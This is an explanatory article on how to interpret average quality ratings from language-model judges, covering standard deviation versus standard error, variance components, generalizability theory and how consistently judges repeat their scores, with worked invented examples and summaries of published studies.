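# Average quality ratings from language-model judges: what their reliability, their standard deviation and their biases show

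## What an average rating from a judge model is

A judge model, or judge, is a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. The answers usually come from other language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the judge usually works from criteria or a rubric covering such things as correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the answer followed its instructions. To estimate how good an assistant is, a developer can have a judge score a few hundred of its answers and publish the average, often with a standard deviation.

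The practice spread with MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-part questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. People use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and because an open-ended question has no single right answer that a simple program could check for.

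Judges are now more common than human graders in research on text generation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a judge. In 2025, 46% used a judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the judge against humans. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, estimate that a judge takes over a thousand times less time and money than non-expert human graders. The administrative assistants they recruited needed about five hours to grade 47 school essays.

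### How a judge produces a score

A prompt for a judge has a part that stays the same throughout the evaluation and a part that changes with every answer. In the simplest prompts that Dev and colleagues tested, the fixed part is an instruction plus a scoring scale, with a description of each possible score. A program then drops in the question and the answer. The criteria and the descriptions of the scores make up the rubric. A short invented prompt could look like this:

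> Rate the overall quality of the answer below from 1 to 10. A 1 means the answer is wrong or beside the point. A 5 means it is partly right but has a gap that would matter to the person asking. A 10 means it is correct, complete and easy to follow. First explain your rating in one sentence, then give it in this form: {"score": whole number from 1 to 10}. The question was "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and the answer was "At fridge temperature the starch in bread crystallises more quickly than on the counter, which makes the crumb firm."

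The judge might reply: "The cause is right and clearly put, though the answer could have added that freezing avoids the problem. {"score": 8}". A program extracts the 8 from the score field and ignores the rest. A score, such as this 8, is the number a judge gives to one answer seen alone. A run is one scoring of one answer by one judge, and repeated runs use exactly the same input.

If the reply breaks the format, whoever runs the evaluation has no number to read and must either ask again or drop the answer. In one of their 2023 tests, Zheng and colleagues got badly formatted replies up to 3.8% of the time from GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, and never from GPT-4. Some models can now reply in a fixed structure. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used that option with Google's Gemini models and extracted the result from ordinary text with the others.

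Rubrics differ a lot. The MT-Bench prompt lists six factors, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and calls for a rating from 1 to 10 without defining any of the ten numbers. One of Soumik's prompts calls for five ratings from 1 to 5, on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. More detailed rubrics don't necessarily produce better ratings. When Dev and colleagues split a rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria, the judge's scores were generally further from the experts' scores than when one prompt held the whole rubric.

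Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) point out in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that LLM judges have no standard design. They had ten models rate the same sentences for toxicity and for positive or negative sentiment, using three levels of prompt detail and four number ranges, and converted all the results to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the number range shifted a judge's average rating by a mean of 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment. The shift reached 0.93 points in an extreme case, and the range from −3 to 3 caused most of the differences.

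A judge is a model together with its prompt and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Two companies can therefore use the same model and have different judges, because their prompts or settings differ.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. This pairwise verdict is a letter or the word "tie", so there are no ten-point ratings to average. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins.

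Pairwise judging takes many more verdicts as the number of models grows. To rank six models on 80 questions, a judge has to give 480 scores, or 1,200 pairwise verdicts if it compares every pair. With twenty models, it has to give 1,600 scores or 15,200 verdicts. A pairwise verdict also needs a second answer to compare with, and it doesn't show how good the winner is, because both answers may be poor.

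Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge that scores one answer at a time may miss small differences between answers, and that scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is the judge. They also compared the two methods by converting GPT-4's separate scores into verdicts, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, these matched GPT-4's direct pairwise verdicts 97% of the time when both methods picked a winner, but only 70% of the time when ties were included. The two methods rarely picked opposite winners, but one often found a tie where the other picked a winner.

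Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

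### Average, standard deviation and standard error

If a judge model scores five answers 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9, its average rating is the sum of those scores divided by five, which is 8.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average. Here the distances are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4. Dividing by one less than the number of scores gives 1, and the square root of that is 1, so the standard deviation is 1 point. (The square of the standard deviation, before taking the root, is the variance.)

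A standard deviation measures the spread of a particular set of numbers. For a judge model's ratings, that set could be the scores of many different answers, the repeated scores of a single answer, or the average scores of whole topics. These sets usually have different standard deviations, so a reported figure can't be interpreted without knowing which set it describes.

The standard error measures something else, namely how uncertain the average is. For independent numbers it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of how many there are:

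standard error = standard deviation / √n

The standard error of the five scores above is 1/√5, or about 0.45. With 500 answers and the same spread, the standard deviation would still be 1, but the standard error would drop to about 0.045. Habibzadeh (2025) makes the same distinction for medical papers in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*. The standard deviation shows how dispersed the data are, and the standard error shows how precise the average is. Clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation and basic science papers the standard error, so an unlabelled "8 ± 0.45" is ambiguous.

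That formula applies only if the scores are independent. Scoring the same five answers a hundred times would also produce 500 scores. They would show precisely how this judge rates those five answers, but would add no information about answers that nobody collected.

Averaging also assumes that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 8 to 9. Strictly speaking, ratings from 1 to 10 are ordered categories, like "poor", "fair" and "good", and the steps between them may not be equal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treating such ratings as ordinary numbers is usually defensible if there are at least five categories and they are roughly evenly spaced. A ten-point scale has enough categories, but whether they are evenly spaced depends on how the judge uses them.

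### Reliability and validity

Someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale three times, and it shows 72 each time. The scale is reliable because it gives the same reading for the same weight, but its readings are 2 kilograms too high, and taking more of them won't reduce the error. A second scale shows 68, 71 and 71, so it is less reliable, but its average is the correct weight of 70.

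The first scale has systematic error, which shifts every reading the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. The second has random error, which tends to cancel out when someone averages many readings. Judges can have both. As Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, "a biased judge can be perfectly reliable yet invalid". Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out bias, because they can share the same one, just as two scales from the same faulty batch can both read 2 kilograms high.

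Validity is the extent to which scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. What a judge should measure is less obvious than it is for the bathroom scale, because "quality" can mean correctness, helpfulness, clarity or some mixture. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own work is limited by combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. An 8 could go to a dull answer with no mistakes or to a lively one with a small mistake.

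*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union). It tells evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they start, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Reliability needs a little more care too, because repeating a reading is not quite enough. A scale with its needle stuck at 72 repeats itself perfectly, for every member of the family. How closely a judge repeats its own scores on the same answers is its self-consistency, and a judge that gives everything an 8 has as much of that as anyone could want. The reliability coefficient is stricter. It is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between answers and not measurement error:

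reliability = variance from differences between answers / total variance

If differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.8 and measurement error contributes 0.2, the reliability coefficient is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. If the judge makes errors of the same size on answers that are nearly alike, so that differences between them contribute only 0.05, the coefficient falls to 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The judge is no more erratic than before, but the answers differ less, so error makes up a larger share of the variance. A reliability coefficient therefore describes a judge and a set of answers together. Stanford AIMS Lab mostly applies the same idea to whole models evaluated on a benchmark, where the differences of interest are between models.

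### An invented result: 8.6 out of 10

Suppose a company has built an assistant and wants to publish a figure for its quality. The company writes 20 questions on each of 10 topics, from cooking to tax, and collects one answer to each question. A judge model scores each of the 200 answers three times from 1 to 10, and the 600 scores average 8.6. The company reports an average quality of 8.6 out of 10, "consistent across topics, SD 0.29".

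The 8.6 for the company's assistant does not show that it ranks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which got 7.94 and 8.99 on MT-Bench in 2023. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored each half of 80 two-part questions, and the published figure was the average of those 160 scores. The company used different questions, a different prompt and a different judge, so its score is not directly comparable.

"Consistent across topics" is harder to interpret, because readers could take it in different ways. A customer may take it to mean that the assistant is about as good on tax as on cooking. An engineer at the company may take it to mean that the judge is steady, so that if next month's version of the assistant gets 8.3, the assistant has probably got worse. A manager deciding whether to release the assistant to the public may take it to mean that the ratings are right, so that people who know about tax and cooking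 would also rate the answers near 8.6.

For the bathroom scale, the three claims would be that everyone in the family weighs about the same, that the scale gives the same reading when the same person steps on it again, and that the reading is correct. Any of them could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. The company also doesn't say which numbers the 0.29 was calculated from. They could be the 600 individual scores, the average scores of the 200 answers over three runs each, or the averages of the 10 topics.

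## Working out what the standard deviation measures

The company calculated its figure of 0.29 by averaging the 60 scores in each topic and taking the standard deviation of the ten averages. It could also have reported a standard deviation of 0.04, 0.60 or 1.10 with the same assistant, judge and questions.

### Splitting a score into parts

The easiest way to see where these figures come from is to write each score as a sum:

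score = overall average + topic effect + question effect + run effect

The topic effect is how far the assistant's usual score on that topic lies above or below 8.6. The question effect is how far the judge's average score for this answer lies from the assistant's usual score on the topic. The run effect is how far this run's score lies from the judge's average score for the same answer. A tax answer might get an 8.0 instead of 8.6 because the assistant is a little weak on tax (−0.3), this answer is worse than most of its tax answers (−0.9), and this run came out high (+0.6).

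The company collected only one answer per question, so its question effect combines how hard the question is with how well the assistant happened to answer it that time. Separating them would require several answers to the same question.

The variance of each effect is called a variance component, the part of a score's variance due to one source. Suppose the components are 0.04 for topics, 0.81 for questions within a topic and 0.36 for runs. If the effects are independent, their variances add up (their standard deviations don't), so a single score has a variance of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.10.

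Variance components in published studies can be about this size. The run-to-run variance in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) was 0.359, almost the same as the 0.36 here. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five models each answer every MT-Bench question ten times and then score all the answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 8.61, with a variance of 0.39 between questions and almost none between repeated answers to the same question. Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker model, averaged 7.13, with a variance of 1.53 between questions.

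Averaging n independent numbers divides their variance by n. A topic average over n questions, with k runs of each answer, therefore has this variance, where σ² stands for a variance component:

variance of a topic average = σ²(topic) + σ²(question)/n + σ²(run)/(nk)

The topic component isn't divided by anything, because all the tax answers share the same tax effect and asking more tax questions doesn't cancel it. With 20 questions and three runs, the variance is 0.04 + 0.0405 + 0.006 = 0.0865, so the standard deviation is 0.29. The other standard deviations are calculated from the same three components.

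| Set of numbers | Variance | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores of all answers | 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Average scores of the 200 answers, three runs each | 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.36/3 | 0.98 |
| Repeated runs of one answer | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Averages of the 10 topics | 0.04 + 0.81/20 + 0.36/60 | 0.29 |
| Overall averages from repeated passes through the same 200 answers | 0.36/200 | 0.04 |

The 0.04 in the last row is the SD of the overall average across repeated passes. In one pass, the judge scores each of the 200 answers once, and the company averages the 200 scores. Three passes might produce averages of 8.56, 8.60 and 8.64, which have an SD of 0.04. The topics and questions are the same in every pass, so only the run effects change, and they nearly cancel out when averaged over 200 answers.

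### How much of the 0.29 comes from topics

If the assistant were equally good on every topic, the topic component would be zero, but the topic averages would still differ because some topics would happen to get easier questions or luckier runs. The variance of these averages would be 0.0405 + 0.006 = 0.0465, for an SD of 0.22. The company could check this by randomly dividing its 200 answers, regardless of topic, into ten groups of 20. The group averages would also have an SD of about 0.22.

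So slightly more than half of the variance behind the SD of 0.29 comes from the choice of questions and the judge's run-to-run noise. Without these two sources, the SD across topics is 0.20. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same inflation in estimates of models' abilities. Noisy estimates vary more than the true values, and subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates corrects for this.

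The figure also depends on how many questions the company asks. With one run per question, the SD of the topic averages would be about 0.52 for five questions per topic and 0.23 for a hundred, so a company could make its assistant look more than twice as consistent just by writing more questions. Extra runs lower the SD much less. With 20 questions per topic, it is 0.31 for one run and 0.29 for three, and no number of runs would bring it below 0.28.

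For someone who asks one question about tax, the quality of the answer varies more than an SD of 0.29 implies. The three-run averages for single answers have an SD of 0.98, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, about one answer in twenty scores below 7. If the SD were 0.29, a score of 7 would be more than five standard deviations below average, and the company would hardly ever see one.

### How uncertain the 8.6 is

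The standard error of the overall average depends on what the company would change if it repeated the evaluation. If the judge scored the same 200 answers another three times each, the standard error would be √(0.36/600), or about 0.02. If the company used new questions on the same ten topics, the standard error would be 0.07. If the ten topics were a random sample from a longer list and the company drew ten new ones, it would be 0.09.

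Dividing 1.10 by the square root of 600 gives 0.045, which is wrong for all three because the 600 scores aren't independent. Each answer has three scores, and each topic has 60. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups, because scores within a group tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 for Anthropic models, and the clustered one gave 1.34.

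The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions asked, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly the same but have different uncertainties, because only the uncertainty for generalized accuracy has to allow for the choice of questions. The company's readers will mostly want generalized accuracy, since they won't be asking the assistant those same 200 questions.

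Even the 0.09 does not account for differences between judges. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 7.91 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding questions would not close that gap. The company used one judge with one prompt, and Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that such a design cannot provide a variance component for the judge.

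### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has a method for keeping track of all this, called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Examiners usually apply it to student work marked by several people, to find out whether other tasks or markers would have led to the same result.

The first step is to choose the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores are meant to measure. In a test it is usually the student, and for the company it could be the answer or the topic. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the whole AI system, because people mostly use benchmarks to decide which system is better. With 42 systems and nine judges, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores on two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

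The evaluator next identifies the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different without changing what the evaluator wants to measure. Questions, runs, judges and prompt wordings can be facets. If every judge scores every answer, the design is crossed. If each topic has its own questions, the questions are nested within topics, so a hard question about tax can lower only the tax average.

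A generalizability study, or G-study, then estimates the variance components. For a balanced design like the company's, this takes three steps:

1. Compute the variance of the three scores of each answer, and average it over all answers. This estimates the run component, 0.36.
2. Compute the variance of the answers' average scores within each topic, and average it over the topics. This comes to 0.93. Run noise contributes 0.36/3 = 0.12 of it, which leaves 0.81 for questions.
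3. Compute the variance of the topic averages, 0.0865. Questions and runs contribute 0.93/20 = 0.0465 of it, which leaves 0.04 for topics.

In practice the estimates won't be this neat. With only ten topics, the topic component is much less certain than the other two. Subtraction can even produce a negative variance, which researchers usually replace with zero. If the company had run the judge only once per answer, it could still have done the third step, but it couldn't have separated the variation between questions from the variation between runs. A small pilot with repeated runs can be enough to estimate the run component.

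The last step is a decision study, or D-study, which puts the estimated components into the formula for designs that nobody has run yet. The company paid for 600 judge calls. If it had used them for 60 questions per topic with one run each, questions and runs would have contributed 0.0195 to the variance of a topic average instead of 0.0465. The error in each topic average would have dropped from 0.22 to 0.14 points, but the company would have needed 400 more questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes such projections for a safety benchmark. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each reduced the projected standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight runs reduced it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original design.

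### Relative and absolute coefficients

Generalizability theory has two versions of the reliability coefficient, and they differ in what they count as error:

relative coefficient = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + error that changes the order)

absolute coefficient = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + error that changes the order + error that shifts all scores together)

Suppose a second judge gives every answer exactly one point less than the first. The two judges rank the answers identically, so the relative coefficient doesn't change. The absolute coefficient falls, because an answer's score now depends on which judge rated it.

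The relative coefficient suits ranking answers or correlating scores with something else. The absolute coefficient applies when the number itself matters, for example if the company releases the assistant only above 8.5, or compares its 8.6 with a human average or another company's figure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares scores from several providers' models. Averaged over the qualities measured, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in a score, so a fixed threshold would be risky with scores like those.

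The coefficient depends as much on the object of measurement as on the version used. If the company wants to tell good answers from bad ones, the signal is 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85, the error after three runs is 0.12, and the coefficient is 0.88. For telling strong topics from weak ones, the signal is 0.04, the error is 0.0465, and the coefficient is 0.46. (The relative and absolute versions are equal here because no two topics share a question and the design has only one judge.) The same 600 scores are therefore quite good for finding weak answers but poor for finding weak topics.

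A reliability coefficient can cover only the factors that the study varied. For example, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports a coefficient for single judges that counts only run-to-run variation as error.

### Rating learners' English requests

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial that applies the whole method to ratings of learners' language. In its example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time on an assignment. Three models rate how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which gives 7,200 ratings. Kishore generated the data from known variance components, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't measure any real model.

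Repeated runs agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .91 to .94 (where 1 is perfect agreement) for every combination of prompt and model. But a single rating looked less reliable when Kishore counted prompts and models as sources of error, with a relative coefficient of .74 and an absolute one of .67.

The variance components explain the drop. The variance between the learners' requests was 1.089, and run-to-run variation and unexplained error together had a variance of 0.108. The three models also differed in which requests they rated higher, with a variance of 0.154. Each model's pattern was consistent from run to run, so without a comparison between models it looked like real differences between requests.

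Kishore then projected the coefficients for other designs.

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models are better than five runs of one combination. Adding runs to go from 12 ratings to 60 gains almost nothing.

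A researcher who cares only about these three models can treat them as fixed. Their disagreements then count as part of what the panel measures, and the relative coefficient for the 12-rating design rises from .93 to .98. This is legitimate, but the higher coefficient applies only to these three models. The components for prompts and models are also very uncertain, because the study had only four prompts and three models. The component for differences in the models' severity was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

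Kishore had also made all three models rate longer requests higher, which human raters didn't do. The coefficients couldn't show this bias, because the models shared it and it counted as a real difference between requests.

### Scoring essays in Chinese

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used real essays. Thirty students of Mandarin at US colleges each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, using tasks from a national exam in Chinese. Two trained human raters and seven AI models scored the 120 essays from 0 to 6. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

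Students were the object of measurement, and tasks and raters were the facets. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI models. The AI models disagreed more than the humans about which students were better, which lowers a relative coefficient. They differed less in average severity, but differences in severity don't affect this coefficient.

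Most of the difference came from the residual, which combines leftover disagreement with random error. For the stories, the AI scores had a variance of 0.345 between students. Another 0.130 came from students doing better on one story than the other, 0.094 from raters ranking students differently, and 0.311 from the residual. With one story and one AI rater, the relative coefficient is 0.345 divided by the total of 0.880, or 0.39. With one human rater, it is 0.57.

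Studies of raters more often report the correlation between two raters who score the same essays. In the same study, this correlation for AI models was 0.54 on the stories and 0.65 on the emails, which looks considerably better. But it treats the task as fixed, so it counts a student's luck with a particular task as ability. Allowing for other tasks reduced the coefficient for the emails from 0.65 to 0.29 for AI models and from 0.85 to 0.54 for human raters.

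If severity also counts as error, the gap between humans and AI models gets smaller. The published components give an absolute coefficient of about 0.42 for humans and 0.34 for AI models, with one story and one rater. A teacher would have a clear reason to prefer the human raters for ranking the class, but would have trouble applying a pass mark with either.

### Questions to ask about a published standard deviation

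The meaning of a standard deviation (SD) depends on which scores it was calculated from. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the SD was about 0.04 to 0.05 over ten runs of one judge, depending on the quality scored, and 0.10 to 0.22 over three judges scoring the same samples. Either could be reported as "the standard deviation of the judge scores".

Column headings don't always show which statistic a table reports. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 120 expert-level questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It collected three sets of answers from each assistant and had a panel of judges grade each set three times. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, which got 59.35% of the points, it reports an SD of 0.15 percentage points between gradings of the same answers, 0.45 between sets of answers and 0.41 over all nine results.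 The headings for these figures all contain "Var", although the figures are standard deviations.

The reader also needs to know how many topics, questions, answers per question, runs and judges there were. Shaik and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence interval from the three sets of answers and got ±1.11 points. Treating the nine results as independent would have given about ±0.3, because it would have counted each set of answers three times. Many papers leave these numbers out. Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

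Finally, the SD depends on what the evaluators averaged before computing it and what they kept the same throughout. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

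The company could answer all these questions in two sentences: "The average was 8.6 across 10 topics, with 20 questions per topic, one answer per question and three scores per answer from one judge. The SD was 0.29 between topic averages, 0.98 between answers' average scores and 0.60 between repeated scores of the same answer."

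## Scoring the same answers again

Run noise is the easiest kind of error to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the right score. The company only needs to have the judge score the same answers again and see how much the scores change. A stricter test also makes a change that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reversing the order of two answers or replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym. Some judges give almost identical scores when nothing is changed but still do badly on the stricter test.

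### Running identical repeats

For an identical repeat, the company sends the judge the same prompt, question and answer in a new conversation, with the same model version and settings. It has to turn off response caching, or the system may return the stored reply from the first run. It should also keep the full replies, because Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found that badly formatted replies sometimes led to wrong scores, which can look like run noise.

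Suppose four of the company's answers got these scores:

| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.67 | 0.58 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9.33 | 0.58 |

The SD of each answer's scores can help identify answers that the judge scores erratically, although three runs are too few to conclude much about any one answer. The typical SD is the square root of the average of the four variances, as in a G-study. The average variance is 0.42, so the typical SD is 0.65. Averaging the SDs instead would give 0.54, which is too low.

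The exact-repeat rate is the share of pairs of runs in which an answer got the same score. Each answer has three pairs, and 5 of the 12 pairs match, so the rate is 42%. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats a change from 9 to 8 the same as a change from 9 to 2. It can also be high by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a task with two labels, one of which is right 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items.

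The intraclass correlation is the reliability coefficient of a single run, counting only run noise as error. The four averages above have a variance of 1.07. Run noise contributes 0.42/3 = 0.14 of this, and differences between answers contribute the remaining 0.93. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.93/(0.93 + 0.42) = 0.69. For all 200 of the company's answers, it is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.36) = 0.70.

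Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is how much the scores of the same answer differ, and the expected disagreement is how much any two scores in the table differ. Measured by squared differences, these are 0.83 and 2.36, so alpha is 0.65. An alpha of 1 means the scores repeat exactly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha also works for pairwise verdicts, which an average or SD can't summarise. In a 2024 study of judges' reliability, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty instead used McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing.

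### How well judges repeat themselves

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small and now old OpenAI models. Each judge scored the same 58 answers, two for each of 29 tasks, 50 times at temperature 1. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so a single score had a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets, which lowered both coefficients.

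The two judges also compared the answers to each task directly, 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that task. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had flip rates above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. The experiment shuffled which answer came first, so the 13.6% includes both run noise and the effect of answer order.

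Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each, with random sampling turned on. One task was SummaC, in which the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with an article. Another was choosing between two conversations from MT-Bench. Alpha was well below 1 on both:

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
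| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Researchers often ask for at least 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

The same judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alpha for fluency. Alpha can be low even if the fluency scores changed no more than the others did. If nearly every summary is fluent and gets nearly the same score, the expected disagreement is tiny, and a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

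Lau had five models score a company chatbot's answers ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores varied the most. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers nearly the same accuracy score every time, but on a few questions it switched between 0 and 1, the two ends of the scale. An average SD over all questions would hide this, so it helps to look separately at the answers whose scores varied most.

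Newer judges have been more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 17 judges, the newest from March 2026, repeat pairwise verdicts three to five times. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.96 and 0.97, and GPT-5.4 got 0.93 on both. The MT-Bench figures are far above those of Haldar and Hockenmaier, but the experiments differ in their settings as well as the age of their models. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and switched off or limited the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer.

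Reasoning may make a judge less repeatable. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sent four judges identical prompts in three separate passes. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which ran without reasoning, changed 1.6–4.3% of their verdicts between passes. The reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11.2–14.9%. There were only two judges of each kind, so other differences between the models could explain the gap. Still, a judge that reasons at length may be less repeatable than the judges in the test by Norman and colleagues.

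Judges' rankings are especially hard to repeat when the answers are nearly alike. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert pictures of tables into web code and then revise each result seven times. Judges scored all eight versions, but ranked them differently when they scored them again. The judge that guided the revisions also gave equal scores to 37.5–49.1% of pairs of different versions. Such a judge might still separate good tables from bad ones, but it is not much use for finding the best of eight similar attempts.

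### What temperature 0 does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how the program picks one. Suppose a judge is about to write its score, and the probabilities are 10% for a 7, 50% for an 8 and 40% for a 9. At temperature 1, the program draws at random with these probabilities, so repeated scores will average 8.3, with an SD of 0.64. A temperature of 0.5 shifts the probabilities to about 2%, 60% and 38%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the score is 8 every time.

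In practice, some variation often remains. Providers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences can depend on which requests share a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one is more probable. One changed word early in the judge's explanation can lead to a different score. In some models, sampling also can't be fully controlled. Zarei and colleagues could not set a temperature for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-OSS-120b kept sampling during its reasoning.

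Temperature 0 helps some models more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining flips to technical effects like those above, though changes in answer order could also cause some of them. Lau found that temperature 0 made scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini steadier and removed nearly all variation from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' average scores were about the same at both temperatures.

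A judge can score more consistently without being more accurate. In the example above, the judge always gives an 8 at temperature 0, even though it assigned a 9 almost the same probability. If the answer deserves a 9, every run will be wrong, and the identical scores will hide how close the two probabilities were.

Haldar and Hockenmaier could test this on SummaC because people had already labelled its summaries as consistent or inconsistent. The table shows each judge's percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of summary.

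| Judge | One run, sampling on | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

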